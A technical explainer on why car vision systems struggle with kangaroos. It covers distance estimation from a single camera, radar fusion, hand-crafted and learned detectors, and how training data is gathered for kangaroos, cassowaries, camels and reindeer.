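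A car can also estimate the time to collision directly, without measuring distance. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, calculated it from the size and position of vehicles in the picture. An object grows in the picture as the car approaches, and its size divided by its rate of growth is the time left. The calculation doesn't need the object's real size or any information about the road. At 100 km/h, the image of an animal 40 metres ahead grows by about 7% in a tenth of a second. If a 1.2-metre kangaroo crouches by 8 centimetres in that time, its image stops growing taller and the calculation no longer predicts a collision. The method suits vehicles much better because they keep their shape.

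### Camera pitch and smoothing over time

Small movements of the car routinely cause errors about as large as the 16 metres a hop can add to a distance estimate. When a car brakes, its nose dips, everything in the picture moves up, and an animal's feet seem nearer to the horizon. An uncorrected pitch of half a degree changes a 40-metre estimate to about 53 metres if the nose dips and 32 metres if it rises. At 80 metres, the same pitch gives about 160 or 53 metres. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) derives this rapid growth with distance for any small error in the stored relation between picture and road.

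A hop 0.4 metres high at a distance of 40 metres has the same effect as a camera pitch of 0.57 degrees. Any system that depends on ground contact must already correct errors this large, so a hop alone may not make it fail. But the usual corrections are not easy to apply to hops.

Software can correct for pitch if it can measure it. *CHARM3R* (2025) gives the ground-contact formula with a pitch angle included. One way to find this angle is from the vanishing point, where the lane markings seem to meet. Pitch shifts the whole image, including the vanishing point, but a hop shifts only the animal, so this correction does not remove the effect of the hop.

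Estimating distance from an object's known size hardly requires correcting for camera pitch. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) uses the characters on number plates, which have a legally fixed size. For a camera pitched at three degrees, a one-degree error in the pitch changes the result by only about 0.09%. The same error would change a ground-contact estimate of 40 metres to 27 or 80, depending on the direction of the error. No part of an animal has a standard size, so its distance has to be estimated either from ground contact, which depends on pitch, or from a guess at its height.

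The other remedy is to average over time. In a patent application, Stein, Ferencz and Avni measure a vehicle's width in several successive pictures, smooth the results with a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining a prediction with each new measurement), and calculate distance from the smoothed width. This works because a vehicle's width stays the same, so any variation between pictures must be measurement error, whereas a kangaroo's outline does vary.

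Averaging ground-contact estimates reduces pitch errors, which occur in both directions and partly cancel out, but it can't remove the error from a kangaroo's hop, which always makes the animal seem too far away. If the feet peak at 0.4 metres, the average over a full hop is still 16% to 18% too long, so a kangaroo 40 metres away would seem to be about 47 metres away. Software could use the shortest recent estimate instead, but it would also keep every pitch error that made something seem too close, which would increase false positives.

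Smoothing the distance estimate over several hops also takes time. One hop lasts 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 11 to 14 metres. A kangaroo hopping at 6 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in about 0.6 seconds, little more than one hop. To average several hops, the software would need to have tracked the animal while it was still on the verge.

### Why radar might not have solved it

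A radar's distance measurement changes little when an animal hops or the car pitches, and Volvo's system had a radar as well as a camera. The camera's ground-contact error should therefore not have affected the braking, unless something in how the system combined the two sensors' data let it through. The explanations below are inferred from how such systems generally work, and Volvo has not confirmed any of them.

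The camera and radar positions may have differed too much for the software to match them. Sensor fusion typically pairs two detections only if their positions lie within a set margin. If the radar places an object at 40 metres and the camera places a kangaroo at 56, a margin of 5 metres would rule out the pair. The software would then have no object class for the radar echo and no confirmed distance for the kangaroo. The two would match again on landing, but only for the 0.10 to 0.17 seconds that the feet are down, when a camera taking 30 pictures a second gets three to five pictures. If the software needs more consecutive matches than that before it acts, each new hop would reset the count.

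The radar may also have received too weak an echo. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an animal returns one-sixteenth as much energy at 80 metres as at 40, and a smaller animal generally returns less than a larger one. Volvo's radar was used to detect moving objects. An animal walking straight across the road produces almost the same radar signal as a fence post, so software that filters out stationary objects could discard its echo too. The car would then have to rely on the camera's distance alone. The same would apply to a moose crossing the road, except that its echo would generally be stronger.

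The radar may instead have measured the distance correctly but been unable to trigger the brakes alone, because Volvo wanted the camera to identify an object first. *EMS-Vision* (Hofmann, Rieder and Dickmanns, 2000) describes an earlier system for following traffic on fast roads that also combined radar with a camera, but could run at different performance levels depending on what it was able to perceive. A car could similarly brake more gently, or only warn, when only the radar detects an object. This would cause more false positives from signs, bridges and other harmless objects.

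It is also possible that Pickett was describing the camera's own distance estimate, which engineers would see in their recordings, and that the estimate combining camera and radar was more accurate. If the camera needs radar to help judge distance, that does not by itself mean the car will fail to brake.

Volvo's statements best support the explanation that the camera must identify the animal, but that explanation does not involve distance. The mismatch between sensors best explains why a hop would matter in a car with radar. Recording the camera and radar distances through a few hops, and noting when the software matched them, would settle the question.

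### Measuring distance without a flat road

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without reference to the road. An object's position differs between the two pictures by a sideways shift of f × B / Z pixels, where B is the distance between the cameras. A hop moves the animal up by the same amount in both pictures, so the sideways shift does not change. With the lens from the earlier examples and cameras 30 centimetres apart, the shift is only 7.5 pixels at 40 metres, and an error of one pixel gives an estimate of 35 or 46 metres. Stereo systems therefore need to match the pictures to a fraction of a pixel, and *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* recommends long lenses and widely spaced cameras. *Safety of Stereo Driver Assistance Systems* (2015) adds that stereo follows large objects such as trucks slightly better than small ones such as pedestrians, and that a completely safe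 system will issue many unnecessary warnings if its designers choose the settings carelessly.

Lidar measures distance without relying on the road or a second view. For the main kangaroo detection study, *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (2018), Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi trained their detector on depth images like those from stereo cameras or lidar, in which each pixel holds a distance. They argued that depth from one colour camera is less reliable and that thermal cameras provide none. Their kangaroos were 10 to 50 metres from the simulated cameras, which covers the distances in the examples above.

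Many newer systems estimate distance with a single camera and a neural network trained on pictures with known distances. The flat-road formula isn't built into such a network, but the network can learn the same rule because nearly everything in its training pictures stands on the road. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tested which cues a depth network used by separating an object's position in the picture from its apparent size. With both cues, the network estimated distance successfully. With position alone, its estimates were slightly too long and more variable. A network that relies on position would probably place a hopping kangaroo too far away, much as the formula does. Training it on pictures of animals in mid-hop, with the correct distances, might correct this error.

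Research on single-camera detection in 2025 and 2026 has begun to address the flat-road assumption, though mostly for detecting vehicles. *CHARM3R* deals with cameras mounted at a different height from those in the training data. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which covers the same method, reports that this height change makes the network's learned distances and the ground-based ones err in opposite directions, so the method averages them. Averaging would help less with a hop. If the learned estimate were exactly right at 40 metres and the ground-based one were 56, the average would be 48, still 8 metres too far. *CHARM3R* also sketches how to treat a hilly road as a set of flat pieces with different slopes, but does not test this, on the grounds that a flat road is a reasonable assumption for most driving within some distance.

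Ulurak and Kıraç deal with height above the road more directly. They project the picture on to four horizontal planes rather than the road surface alone. The planes run from the road to 1.4 metres above it, roughly half a metre apart. A part of an object that is half a metre up then falls in about the right place on the second plane. The network learns how to combine the four, starting from a separate distance estimate based on size. At the top of a kangaroo's 0.4-metre hop, its feet would be close to the second plane. The network would still have to detect from the picture that the feet were in the air, perhaps from the gap between the animal and its shadow, which may not be visible at night.

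The reported results are for cars. On KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from German roads, the method scored an average precision of 21.66% on the official test at moderate difficulty. The score is low partly because the test is strict, requiring the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 70% by volume. For a car four metres long, an error of about 70 centimetres in distance is enough to fail, though a braking system could tolerate more. Even so, it is hard to place cars exactly with a single camera, although they are rigid, similar in size and plentiful in the training data.

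## Recognising an animal by shape and movement

Volvo wanted the camera to identify an object before the car braked for it, so even a perfect distance measurement was no use until the software had decided that a patch of the picture was an animal. The software receives a picture as a grid of brightness values, which change when the light changes or the animal turns. It therefore converts the patch into measurements that vary less, called features. A rule called a classifier then uses the features to decide whether the patch shows an animal. Until the mid-2010s, engineers mostly designed the features by hand and only the classifier learned from examples, but newer detectors learn both.

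### Histograms of edge directions

The best-known hand-designed feature is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 as a way to find upright people in photographs. It records which way the edges run in each part of an image patch and discards most other information, including overall brightness.

In *Thermal Image-Based Deer Detection to Reduce Accidents Due to Deer-Vehicle Collisions* (2013), Debao Zhou adapted the method to deer. The system used roadside thermal cameras, but the recognition steps are the same for an ordinary camera.

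The software first calculates how brightness changes around each pixel. Suppose the neighbour on the right is 80 units brighter than the one on the left, and the neighbour above is 60 units brighter than the one below. The change has a size of 100 and a direction 37° from horizontal. The software then divides the patch into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and adds up the sizes of the changes in each cell, with a separate total for each of nine ranges of direction, each 20° wide. The example pixel adds 100 to the range from 20° to 40°. Brightness changes vertically across the line of a deer's back, so cells there have large totals near 90°, while cells on the edge of a leg have large totals near 0°. Opposite directions share a range, so a dark deer on a light field gives the same totals as a light deer on a dark one. In Zhou's tests this caused a few false positives, where a dark area inside a brighter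 object happened to be shaped like a deer.

The software then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 and scales the 36 totals in each block to a standard overall size. If poor light halves every change in brightness, the scaling cancels this out. The scaled totals from all the blocks form one list of numbers for the patch. For Zhou's patch of 144 by 104 pixels, the list should have 7,344 entries if the blocks advance one cell at a time. Zhou gives 6,480, which would fit a patch 128 pixels wide, so either the patch size or the list length is probably wrong.

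The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and labels the patch "deer" if the sum is above a threshold. Training picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the sums for deer and the sums for everything else. Zhou trained the classifier on 900 patches with deer and 1,200 without, then added 604 of its false positives to the patches without deer and trained it again.

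The software searches a whole picture by sliding the patch across it, and repeats this at many sizes because a distant deer looks small. This took about 2.3 seconds for a picture of 320 by 240 pixels, and a car at 100 km/h covers 64 metres in that time. Zhou cut the average to 0.17 seconds by searching only bright, and therefore warm, areas whose size and width-to-height ratio suited a deer seen from the side.

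On 1,500 test pictures containing 1,473 deer, the detector missed 54 deer and mistook 32 other things for deer, most of them warm rocks or buildings that resembled a deer's body without legs. Zhou counts both kinds of error against the number of deer, which gives an accuracy of 94.16%. Recall was about 96% and precision about 98%. In a week of road tests from a street-light pole, the accuracy was 91.2%. The training pictures came mainly from one zoo in Duluth, Minnesota, which also supplied test pictures, and the road tests took place in the same city. The scores are therefore good evidence that the method works on deer like those it was trained on, but weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

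### Why side views are not enough

A linear classifier has one weight for each number in the list, so it works like a stencil of edge directions at fixed positions. A leg can shift by a few pixels and stay within its cell, but if it moves by several cells, its edges are multiplied by weights meant for another part of the body. The stencil fits deer seen from the side because they all have a level back with legs beneath it.

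Zhou's detector was trained on deer standing mostly side-on, and in tests it had difficulty once a deer turned to within about 20° of facing directly towards or away from the camera. Hiding a fifth of the body reduced accuracy to 84% if the hidden part was at the front and 92% if it was at the rear. With two-fifths hidden, accuracy fell to 42% and 46% respectively. Grass often hides an animal's legs on a road verge, but Zhou did not report results for that case.

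*Real-time Animal Detection System for Intelligent Vehicles* (Depu Zhou, 2014) describes a two-stage detector built at the University of Ottawa for use in the car. The first stage compares each pixel with its neighbours, records the pattern of lighter and darker ones, and combines many simple tests of these patterns into a weighted vote. It is fast but produces many false positives. In the second stage, two HOG classifiers reject as many of these as they can. The system found about 85% of the target animals, such as moose and cows. This figure is not comparable with the 94% for Debao Zhou's deer detector because it does not account for false positives.

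The Ottawa thesis sorted its animal pictures by whether the head was on the left or the right, and flipped some to get the opposite view. Its two HOG classifiers were probably for the two directions, one each. In 2016, Mammeri, Zhou and Boukerche published a related moose and deer detector that added a third type of feature, the difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. According to Saleh and colleagues, all the pictures used to train, tune and test that detector showed animals from the side, fully visible, in daylight and in the car's path. The thesis also includes tests on infrared video at night, so the daylight limit may apply only to the 2016 paper.

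According to its manual, Volvo's detector needed much the same view. That would be consistent with training mainly on side views, but Volvo has not published its method.

A kangaroo rarely fits such a template. When it sits upright on the verge, it is taller than it is wide and has no level back with legs beneath it. Debao Zhou's filter for width and height would probably discard it before the classifier ran. In a fast hop, the body tips forward and the tail stretches out behind, so the outline becomes long and low. A single linear classifier trained on all these postures would end up with small weights where the postures differ, because the edges in one picture conflict with those in another.

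Viewpoint matters most before the animal moves onto the road, because a car that recognises a kangaroo only when it turns side-on to cross has lost most of the time it had to slow down. A kangaroo crossing straight in front of the car is side-on, the easiest view for all these detectors, but on the verge it can face any direction, with scrub behind it and grass over its feet. Saleh and colleagues point out that kangaroos come from either side of the road, usually at dusk or at night, so pictures of animals standing in the lane by day are poor training data.

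### Pickett's comparison with people

The Truth About Cars quotes Pickett comparing a kangaroo's changing shape to the variety among pedestrians: "short people, tall people, people wearing coats". *Kangaroos steer self-driving cars astray* (Matthews, 2017) leaves out the comparison and joins the remark about shapes to the one about distance, which makes the two problems look like one.

The comparison with people of different heights and clothing is partly fair, but it understates the difficulty with kangaroos. A tall person and a short one have nearly the same outline at different sizes, and a detector already searches at many sizes. A coat hides the waist and widens the body, but the head is still above the shoulders and the feet at the bottom. A kangaroo changes the arrangement of its body parts when it goes from sitting to hopping. A closer human parallel would be a person who stands,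 crouches and then lies down in the road, and a detector trained on walking pedestrians might well miss the person in two of those postures.

Pickett's remark that Volvo recognises people by their walk suggests that the software used a series of pictures rather than one. Movement could help with kangaroos too. A walking person's legs swing alternately, while a kangaroo's hind legs swing together and its back rises and falls with every hop. But a system needs to see at least one full cycle to recognise a gait, and a car at 100 km/h covers about a third of a 40-metre gap in the time of one hop. Gait also can't be used to recognise a sitting kangaroo.

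The animal detectors described here process each picture separately, so none of them recognises an animal by its gait. The Ottawa system also tracked animals by colour from one picture to the next, but it did not use this tracking to identify them. Dalal had proposed a version of HOG that included movement between pictures, but Debao Zhou criticised it as less accurate. In a moving car, the software would also have to subtract the effect of the car's own motion first, because everything in the picture moves.

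### Detectors that learn their own features

*A Novel Animal Detection Technique for Intelligent Vehicles*, another Ottawa thesis, describes convolutional neural networks as the breakthrough after hand-crafted features reached a plateau. These networks pass a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture and add up the weighted brightness values at each position. The first step of HOG also uses a filter, but a person chose its weights of −1, 0 and +1. A convolutional network has thousands of filters in a stack of layers, and training sets all their weights. The early layers usually respond to edges, and later ones to combinations of edges, such as an ear or a haunch.

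Between layers, the network sets negative results to zero. This keeps the layers from reducing to one weighted sum, so the network can accept either a sitting or a hopping outline without averaging the two.

Saleh and colleagues used a design called Faster R-CNN for their kangaroo detector. It is a region-based detector, which means that it first proposes parts of the picture that may contain an object and then examines each one:

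1. Thirteen layers of filters turn the picture, 640 by 480 pixels, into a much coarser grid of features. In the standard version of this network, each grid position covers 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 40 by 30 positions.
2. At every position, a small additional network considers nine boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes (tall, square and wide). That makes 10,800 boxes. It gives each a score for how likely it is to contain a kangaroo, adjusts its edges, and passes on 300 proposals.
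3. The software reduces the features inside each proposal to a grid of 7 by 7, whatever the size of the box.
4. The last layers give each proposal a class score and a final position for its box.

Training penalises errors in a box's position only when the box contains a kangaroo. All the steps are trained together, so nobody has to choose a brightness threshold or a permitted ratio of width to height. The tall and wide anchor boxes fit upright and stretched-out kangaroos.

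Saleh and colleagues compared their detector with a HOG classifier and a shallower network of five layers, and found a large gain over HOG. They trained all three on simulated depth images, and the next section describes how these were made. The table gives average precision in per cent, with the views as seen from the car.

| Detector | Side | Front | Back | All views | Real depth images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
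| HOG with linear classifier | 81.1 | 59.8 | 76.6 | 54.5 | 20 |
| Network with 5 layers | 91.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 54.7 |
| Network with 13 layers | 92.5 | 81.6 | 72.2 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The HOG method needed too much computation to train on all the pictures at once, so Saleh and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three views. Each did reasonably well on its own view, but the three together scored lower than any of them alone, probably because each produced false positives on pictures meant for the other two. Engineers could cover a kangaroo's postures by training a HOG classifier for each posture and direction, but every added classifier would bring more false positives and more computing time.

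The 13-layer network was weak on back views, where the HOG classifier did slightly better. This barely affects its overall score of 92.1%, which is so close to its side-view score that side views must dominate the test. A shortage of back views in training would better explain the low back-view score than the small number in the test set, which is the explanation Saleh and colleagues give, because having few test pictures makes a score unreliable rather than low. If so, a learned detector also does worse on views that were rare in its training data.

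The networks were also faster in the paper. The deeper one processed 9 pictures a second and the shallower one 17, against 4 for HOG. The comparison is unfair to HOG, because the networks ran on a graphics processor and HOG on an ordinary one. With the deeper network, a car at 100 km/h travels about 3 metres between results.

### What the training pictures still decide

A learned detector learns its own features, but people still choose its training pictures and labels. In training, an anchor counts as positive only if it matches a box that someone has drawn, and everything else in the picture counts as background. If a detector's classes are deer and moose, any kangaroos in its training pictures are left unlabelled, and training lowers their scores just as it does for bushes. The proposal step therefore doesn't detect obstacles independently of class, even though it comes before the final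 decision about the class.

If the training pictures include no kangaroos, the result is harder to predict. A kangaroo may share enough features with a deer, such as fur, ears and approximate body size, for the detector to report a large animal. The detector may instead score it just below the threshold, so the driver gets no warning. The output could also change from one picture to the next as the kangaroo moves.

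Flipping and altering pictures is an easy way to add limited variety to a training set. A mirrored picture of a deer facing left works well as a picture of a deer facing right, but no flip or change of brightness can turn a side view into a front view, or a standing kangaroo into one in mid-hop.

### Tests on unfamiliar scenes

The last column of the table above gives a first measure of how detectors cope with unfamiliar images. Saleh and colleagues trained the detectors only on simulated images, then tested them on more than 250 images of live kangaroos, taken at night in an urban traffic setting with a Microsoft Kinect depth camera. The two networks were less than three points apart on simulated kangaroos but more than 31 points apart on real ones, so the simulated results gave almost no indication of which network would transfer better. The real images showed the animals from similar viewpoints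 to the simulated ones, so the drop reflects the change of sensor and scene more than new postures.

Levering, Tomko and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Unsigned Physical Road Incidents from Driver-View Images*, used colour photographs to test transfer to a new place. They trained a network to label road scenes as one of eight kinds of incident, including floods, fallen trees and animals on the road, or as no incident. The network classifies the whole picture without locating the animal, so it is not a detector. In a test with pictures from all their sources, it recognised 129 of 135 animal scenes and mistook 19 of 3,963 ordinary scenes for animal scenes.

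Levering and colleagues then trained a version for animals, floods and snow on photographs from England, Scotland and Ireland, along with pictures from the web, and tested it on photographs from Wales. It recognised all 73 animal scenes but also reported animals in 10 of 63 ordinary scenes, or 16%, compared with 0.5% in the first test. That many false positives would make it useless for braking on country roads.

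Part of that increase is probably unrelated to Wales. About three-quarters of the ordinary scenes in the wider collection came from recordings in American and German cities, where a network can learn to associate tall buildings with the absence of sheep. The Welsh scenes came from Geograph, a photographic project with many rural pictures, some of them taken from odd angles. These scenes are harder to tell from a lane with animals on it. The 16% is also imprecise because there were only 63 ordinary Welsh scenes.

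Wales was an easy test for recognising the animals themselves. Levering and colleagues searched Geograph for animals, cows and sheep on the road, so most of the Welsh animals probably belonged to species the network could recognise well. They conclude that performance would fall rapidly in regions that look very different, which is plausible, but they did not test such a region.

Evidence from fixed cameras applies even less directly to driving. Debao Zhou suggested removing false positives such as warm rocks by comparing successive pictures, because rocks stay still. This works with a camera on a pole, but from a moving car the rocks also move across the picture. Cameras that biologists attach to trees to record wildlife also have a constant background, and the animals often pass close to them. A detector that detects many species in such pictures may still miss a small, half-hidden animal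 80 metres down a road.

None of these experiments tested whether a detector could find a species left out of its training. This question matters most for the S90, because Volvo developed its function on moose, reindeer and cows. A direct test would train a detector on those animals and then run it on road footage of kangaroos sitting, standing and hopping. The testers would set the confidence threshold to keep false positives per kilometre acceptable, then count the kangaroos detected in each posture. They would also record which animal class the detector assigned, because a kangaroo misclassified as a moose would trigger braking, but its estimated distance could be wrong.

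## Getting training data for a local species

Engineers need road footage of kangaroos to test whether a detector trained on moose also finds kangaroos, and much more of it to train a detector on kangaroos. Such footage is rare for almost any wild species, so researchers who built detectors for kangaroos, cassowaries, camels and reindeer mostly trained them on pictures that were not taken from cars. How far their results apply to driving depends largely on where the pictures came from.

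### Why road footage is scarce

Filming a rare animal can take a long time, even from a fixed spot. For *Endangered Alert*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2024) set up cameras beside a busy road in Far North Queensland to warn drivers of cassowaries, large flightless birds whose road deaths add to their risk of extinction. In an average week, the cameras recorded over 60,000 vehicles and 17 cassowaries. If each bird stayed in view for a minute, a test car passing at a random time would have had about a 1 in 600 chance of filming one.

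More common animals are not easy to film on demand either. In *Saving Christmas*, a study of reindeer detection in Finland, Kämä and Peltonen expect trouble finding reindeer for a driving test because the animals "tend to appear only at times when you would wish they did not". Saleh and colleagues describe an early infrared warning system for moose whose developers used a stand-in for testing, an Icelandic horse with a rider, as a thermal replica of a moose. The horse stood still in most of the nine test scenarios.

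The footage also has to be labelled, which Saleh and colleagues call cumbersome and slow. Drawing the boxes probably takes less time than finding the images that contain the animal. At ten seconds a box, one person could label 17,000 kangaroos in about 47 hours. The colour cameras in Queensland produced 1.4 million images a day, and on an average day two or three cassowaries walked past them.

Public datasets for training driving software contain few animals. *AniDriveQA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 500 images with animals in CODA-LM, a dataset made for unusual driving situations. The standard datasets also mostly show orderly roads in North America, Europe and East Asia, according to *Region-Specific Road Object Detection in African Environments* (Muzata, Nkundineza and Kimotho, 2026).

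Biologists have much larger collections, but they don't film animals from a driver's viewpoint. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) describes SA-FARI, a set of 11,609 videos of 99 wild species from automatic cameras at 741 locations on four continents. In *WildBox*, Shukla, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled zebras, elephants, giraffes and other savanna animals in three dimensions, using drone footage.

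### Simulated kangaroos

Saleh and colleagues avoided both the search and the labelling by generating their training pictures. They used motion capture, which tracks the movement of a body, to record kangaroos standing, walking and hopping, and applied the recordings to a 3D kangaroo model with varying proportions. In Blensor, a program that simulates range scanners, they built four highway scenes with buildings, vehicles, motorcyclists, trees and electricity poles. The simulated kangaroos stood or walked beside the road or behind a tree, then suddenly hopped across, as kangaroos do before many real collisions.

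Four virtual cameras about 1.5 metres above the ground followed the animals at distances of 10 to 50 metres, from the front, the back and both sides. The program scanned each scene twice, once with only the kangaroos and once with only the background. In the first scan every solid pixel belongs to a kangaroo, so software can fit an exact box around the animal without a person drawing it. This produced 17,000 depth images, each with one to four kangaroos. Saleh and colleagues used 12,000 for training and 5,000 for testing.

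They then added noise and distortion to the images, because real depth sensors produce both. They also converted the depth values into colours to make up for the low contrast of depth images.

A depth image suits simulation because it contains only shape. A simulated colour photograph would need convincing fur, headlights, shadows and dust, and a network could learn to rely on any detail the simulator got wrong. However, a detector that uses depth images needs a car with stereo cameras or lidar.

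The best network's average precision fell only from 92.1% on simulated kangaroos to 86.2% on live ones, which is the strongest evidence in this literature that simulated animals can replace filmed ones. However, Saleh and colleagues ran the live test with a Kinect camera, a games accessory that normally measures depth only to about four or five metres. The live kangaroos were therefore probably much closer than the simulated ones and large in the picture, so the score is weak evidence that the network would detect a kangaroo 40 metres up the road.

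Every simulated image also contained at least one kangaroo, and by the paper's description, so did the live ones. A detector can produce a false positive in such an image by boxing a tree next to the kangaroo, but the test does not show how often it would do so over a hundred kilometres of road without kangaroos. The motion recordings also cover only three activities, none of which is sitting or feeding on the verge, although kangaroos are often doing this when a driver could still slow down in time.

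Saleh and colleagues say they used 12,000 training images but later say they trained the networks on 15,000. If the larger number were right, at least 3,000 of the 5,000 test images would also have been training images, and the simulated score of 92.1% would be too high. The larger number is more likely to be a slip in the text, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the live test.

The group had tried simulated depth images two years earlier. In *Kangaroo vehicle collision detection using deep semantic segmentation convolutional neural network*, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2016) trained a network to mark kangaroo pixels and reported an average recall of over 93% on generated test images. A network could reach this figure while also marking much of the background as kangaroo.

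### A cassowary detector that collects its own examples

Li and colleagues had almost no pictures of cassowaries to begin with, and did not want to label any by hand for training. They used two models. A small, fast detector called YOLOv8 ran on a computer at the roadside, and a much larger vision-language model ran on a server. A vision-language model scores how well a piece of text describes part of a picture, so it can look for an animal by name without special training. The two worked in a loop:

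1. The large model found the birds in 89 colour photographs of cassowaries from the web, and another program cut each bird out along its outline.
2. Software pasted the cut-out birds into pictures of the road at the site and blended the edges. It knew where it had put each bird, so the labels came free. The researchers trained the first roadside detector on these pictures.
3. The roadside detector processed the live images and sent a small part of the recordings, about 1.5%, to the server. Most of these were pictures in which it had detected a cassowary, rightly or wrongly.
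4. The large model labelled the new pictures. The researchers set a high confidence threshold, so that it would leave doubtful birds unlabelled instead of guessing.
5. They retrained the roadside detector on the pasted and the newly labelled pictures, sent it back to the road and repeated the process from step 3.

The large model itself was poor at detecting cassowaries, which are rare in its training data too. Li and colleagues therefore gave it several descriptions instead of one, including "flightless bird", "ratite" (the group that includes ostriches and emus) and "black flightless bird". The model used whichever description scored highest, and the software removed overlapping boxes. On pictures from the site, this raised the model's mean average precision from 68.3% to 79.5%.

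Whether adding labels for similar animals helps depends on which of those animals live nearby. Li and colleagues also tried the method on a public set of everyday photographs, where it improved the score for 17 of 19 object classes but lowered it for sheep and cows. The extra labels for sheep included llama and ibex, and the model mistook more things for sheep. Such errors are less likely with cassowaries in Queensland, where a large black flightless bird is almost certainly a cassowary. For kangaroos, the obvious extra label would be "wallaby", and confusing the two would matter less because a driver would want the car to brake for many wallabies as well.

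The first roadside detector, trained only on pasted birds, found the cassowary in just 4.2% of colour images with a bird up to 100 metres away and 2.6% of those with one at 100 to 200 metres. After nine rounds of retraining, the last version found it in 78.5% and 30.0% of these images, respectively. Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that each version reported a cassowary in no more than 0.4% of the images without one. The gain therefore did not come from making the detector less strict.

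A detector that misses the bird in 96% of images can still start the loop, because a bird beside the road appears in many images. The evaluation set has about 80 colour images for each sighting within either range, so even the first version would have found the bird in a few of them. But if the detector misses a bird in every image, the server is unlikely to receive a picture of it, so the next version learns mostly from birds like those the previous one could already find.

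The 4.2% is far below the 86.2% that Saleh and colleagues got from simulated kangaroos, but the tests were very different. The Queensland cameras took colour pictures at up to 100 metres by day, under a strict limit on false positives, while the kangaroo test used depth images of animals that were probably a few metres away. The pasted birds also came from only 89 photographs, with the bird in the centre. Together the studies suggest that artificial pictures can be used to start training a detector, but that its performance on a real road has to be measured there.

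From 30 April to 30 June 2024, the system was connected to an electronic sign that warned drivers. Over the 62 days it detected 194 cassowary sightings, missed 6 and raised 59 false alarms, for a recall of 97% and a precision of 77%. The recall is probably somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues started their list of sightings from the detectors' reports and then checked it against the recordings. A bird missed by every detector and by the people checking would not be on the list.

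The system performed much better per sighting than per image, since it needs to detect a bird in only some of the images that show it. It combined detections from several cameras over time before it switched on the sign, which also removed most false positives. The version used in the trial reported a cassowary in 0.35% of test images without one. At that rate, 1.4 million images a day would produce nearly 5,000 false positives, yet the system raised fewer than one false alarm a day. The test images may also have been harder than ordinary ones, because many came from the detector's mistakes.

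A car could not rely on the same advantage. At 100 km/h it covers the last 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, and it has to brake well before reaching the animal. Its surroundings also change constantly, whereas the Queensland cameras always faced the same road. Even there, false alarms increased when the weather changed in early June, because the detector had been trained on pictures from March and April.

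A car maker could run a similar loop across many cars, with a source of examples that a roadside unit lacks. When a driver brakes hard or swerves, the car could save the pictures from the seconds before, some of which would show animals that the detector had missed. None of the studies discussed here tried this.

### Pictures from the web and the zoo

Researchers with smaller budgets have started from an existing detector, usually one trained on COCO, a public collection of 328,000 photographs with over 2.5 million labelled everyday objects. Such a detector already responds to edges, fur and legs, so it may need only a few hundred pictures to learn a new animal.

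In *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020) mainly wanted to detect cows and dogs on Indian roads. COCO has thousands of labelled examples of each, so they used a region-based detector trained on COCO alone. They ran it on dashcam clips from YouTube, filmed in India, the United States, Australia and other countries. Average precision was 79.5% for cows and 81.1% for dogs.

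Their software also looked for the lane markings. If an animal was in the lane, it issued a stop alert. If not, it followed the centre of the animal's box over five frames to see whether it was moving towards the lane. When an animal outside the lane later entered it, the software gave a warning 84% of the time. Gupta and colleagues give a false alarm rate of 0.026% of "patterns" but do not define a pattern. If it means one frame of video, the rate is about one false alarm every two minutes at 30 frames a second. They also say that their test set was small and that the lane detection went wrong on roads without markings, which are common in the Indian countryside.

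This shortcut doesn't work for most of the species discussed here. The COCO animals that Gupta and colleagues list are cats, dogs, horses, sheep, cows, elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes. The list has no moose, camels or kangaroos, and no deer, although the paper mentions that deer are occasionally seen on Indian roads. A country can get a fairly good detector without collecting pictures only if its road animals are on the list.

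For *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System*, AlNujaidi and AlHabib (2023), two students in Saudi Arabia, gathered 250 pictures of camels in deserts, in captivity and on highways, using a browser extension that downloads every image on a web page. They drew the boxes by hand and retrained four detectors pretrained on COCO. The best one, CenterNet, reached an average precision of 83.4%. Later that year, in *Spot-the-Camel*, AlNujaidi, AlHabib and AlOdhieb (2023) added YOLOv8, which Li and colleagues also used, and it scored 88.1% on the same pictures. Both papers propose roadside warning units as the next step. Neither includes a road test or gives the number of pictures used for testing.

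The 88.1% uses the common standard of 50% overlap, which is loose for a system that relies on the position of an animal's feet. A box of the right size can sit a third of the animal's height too high and still pass. For a camel 2 metres tall, that would put the feet 0.67 metres above the road. A system that estimates distance from where the feet meet the road, using a camera 1.4 metres high, would then place a camel 40 metres away at about 76 metres. AlNujaidi and colleagues also report an average over stricter overlaps, from 50% up to 95%. YOLOv8 drops to 63.2% on this measure, so many of its boxes are evidently only roughly in the right place.

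Kämä and Peltonen found no public thermal images of reindeer. They collected 408 of their own on a cloudy day in October 2023 at Ranua Zoo in northern Finland, using a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. The pictures show domesticated reindeer in 273 cases and the similar European forest reindeer in 135. The camera's sensor has only 80 by 60 pixels, and with its wide lens, a full-grown stag 1.1 metres tall would be two pixels high at 50 metres.

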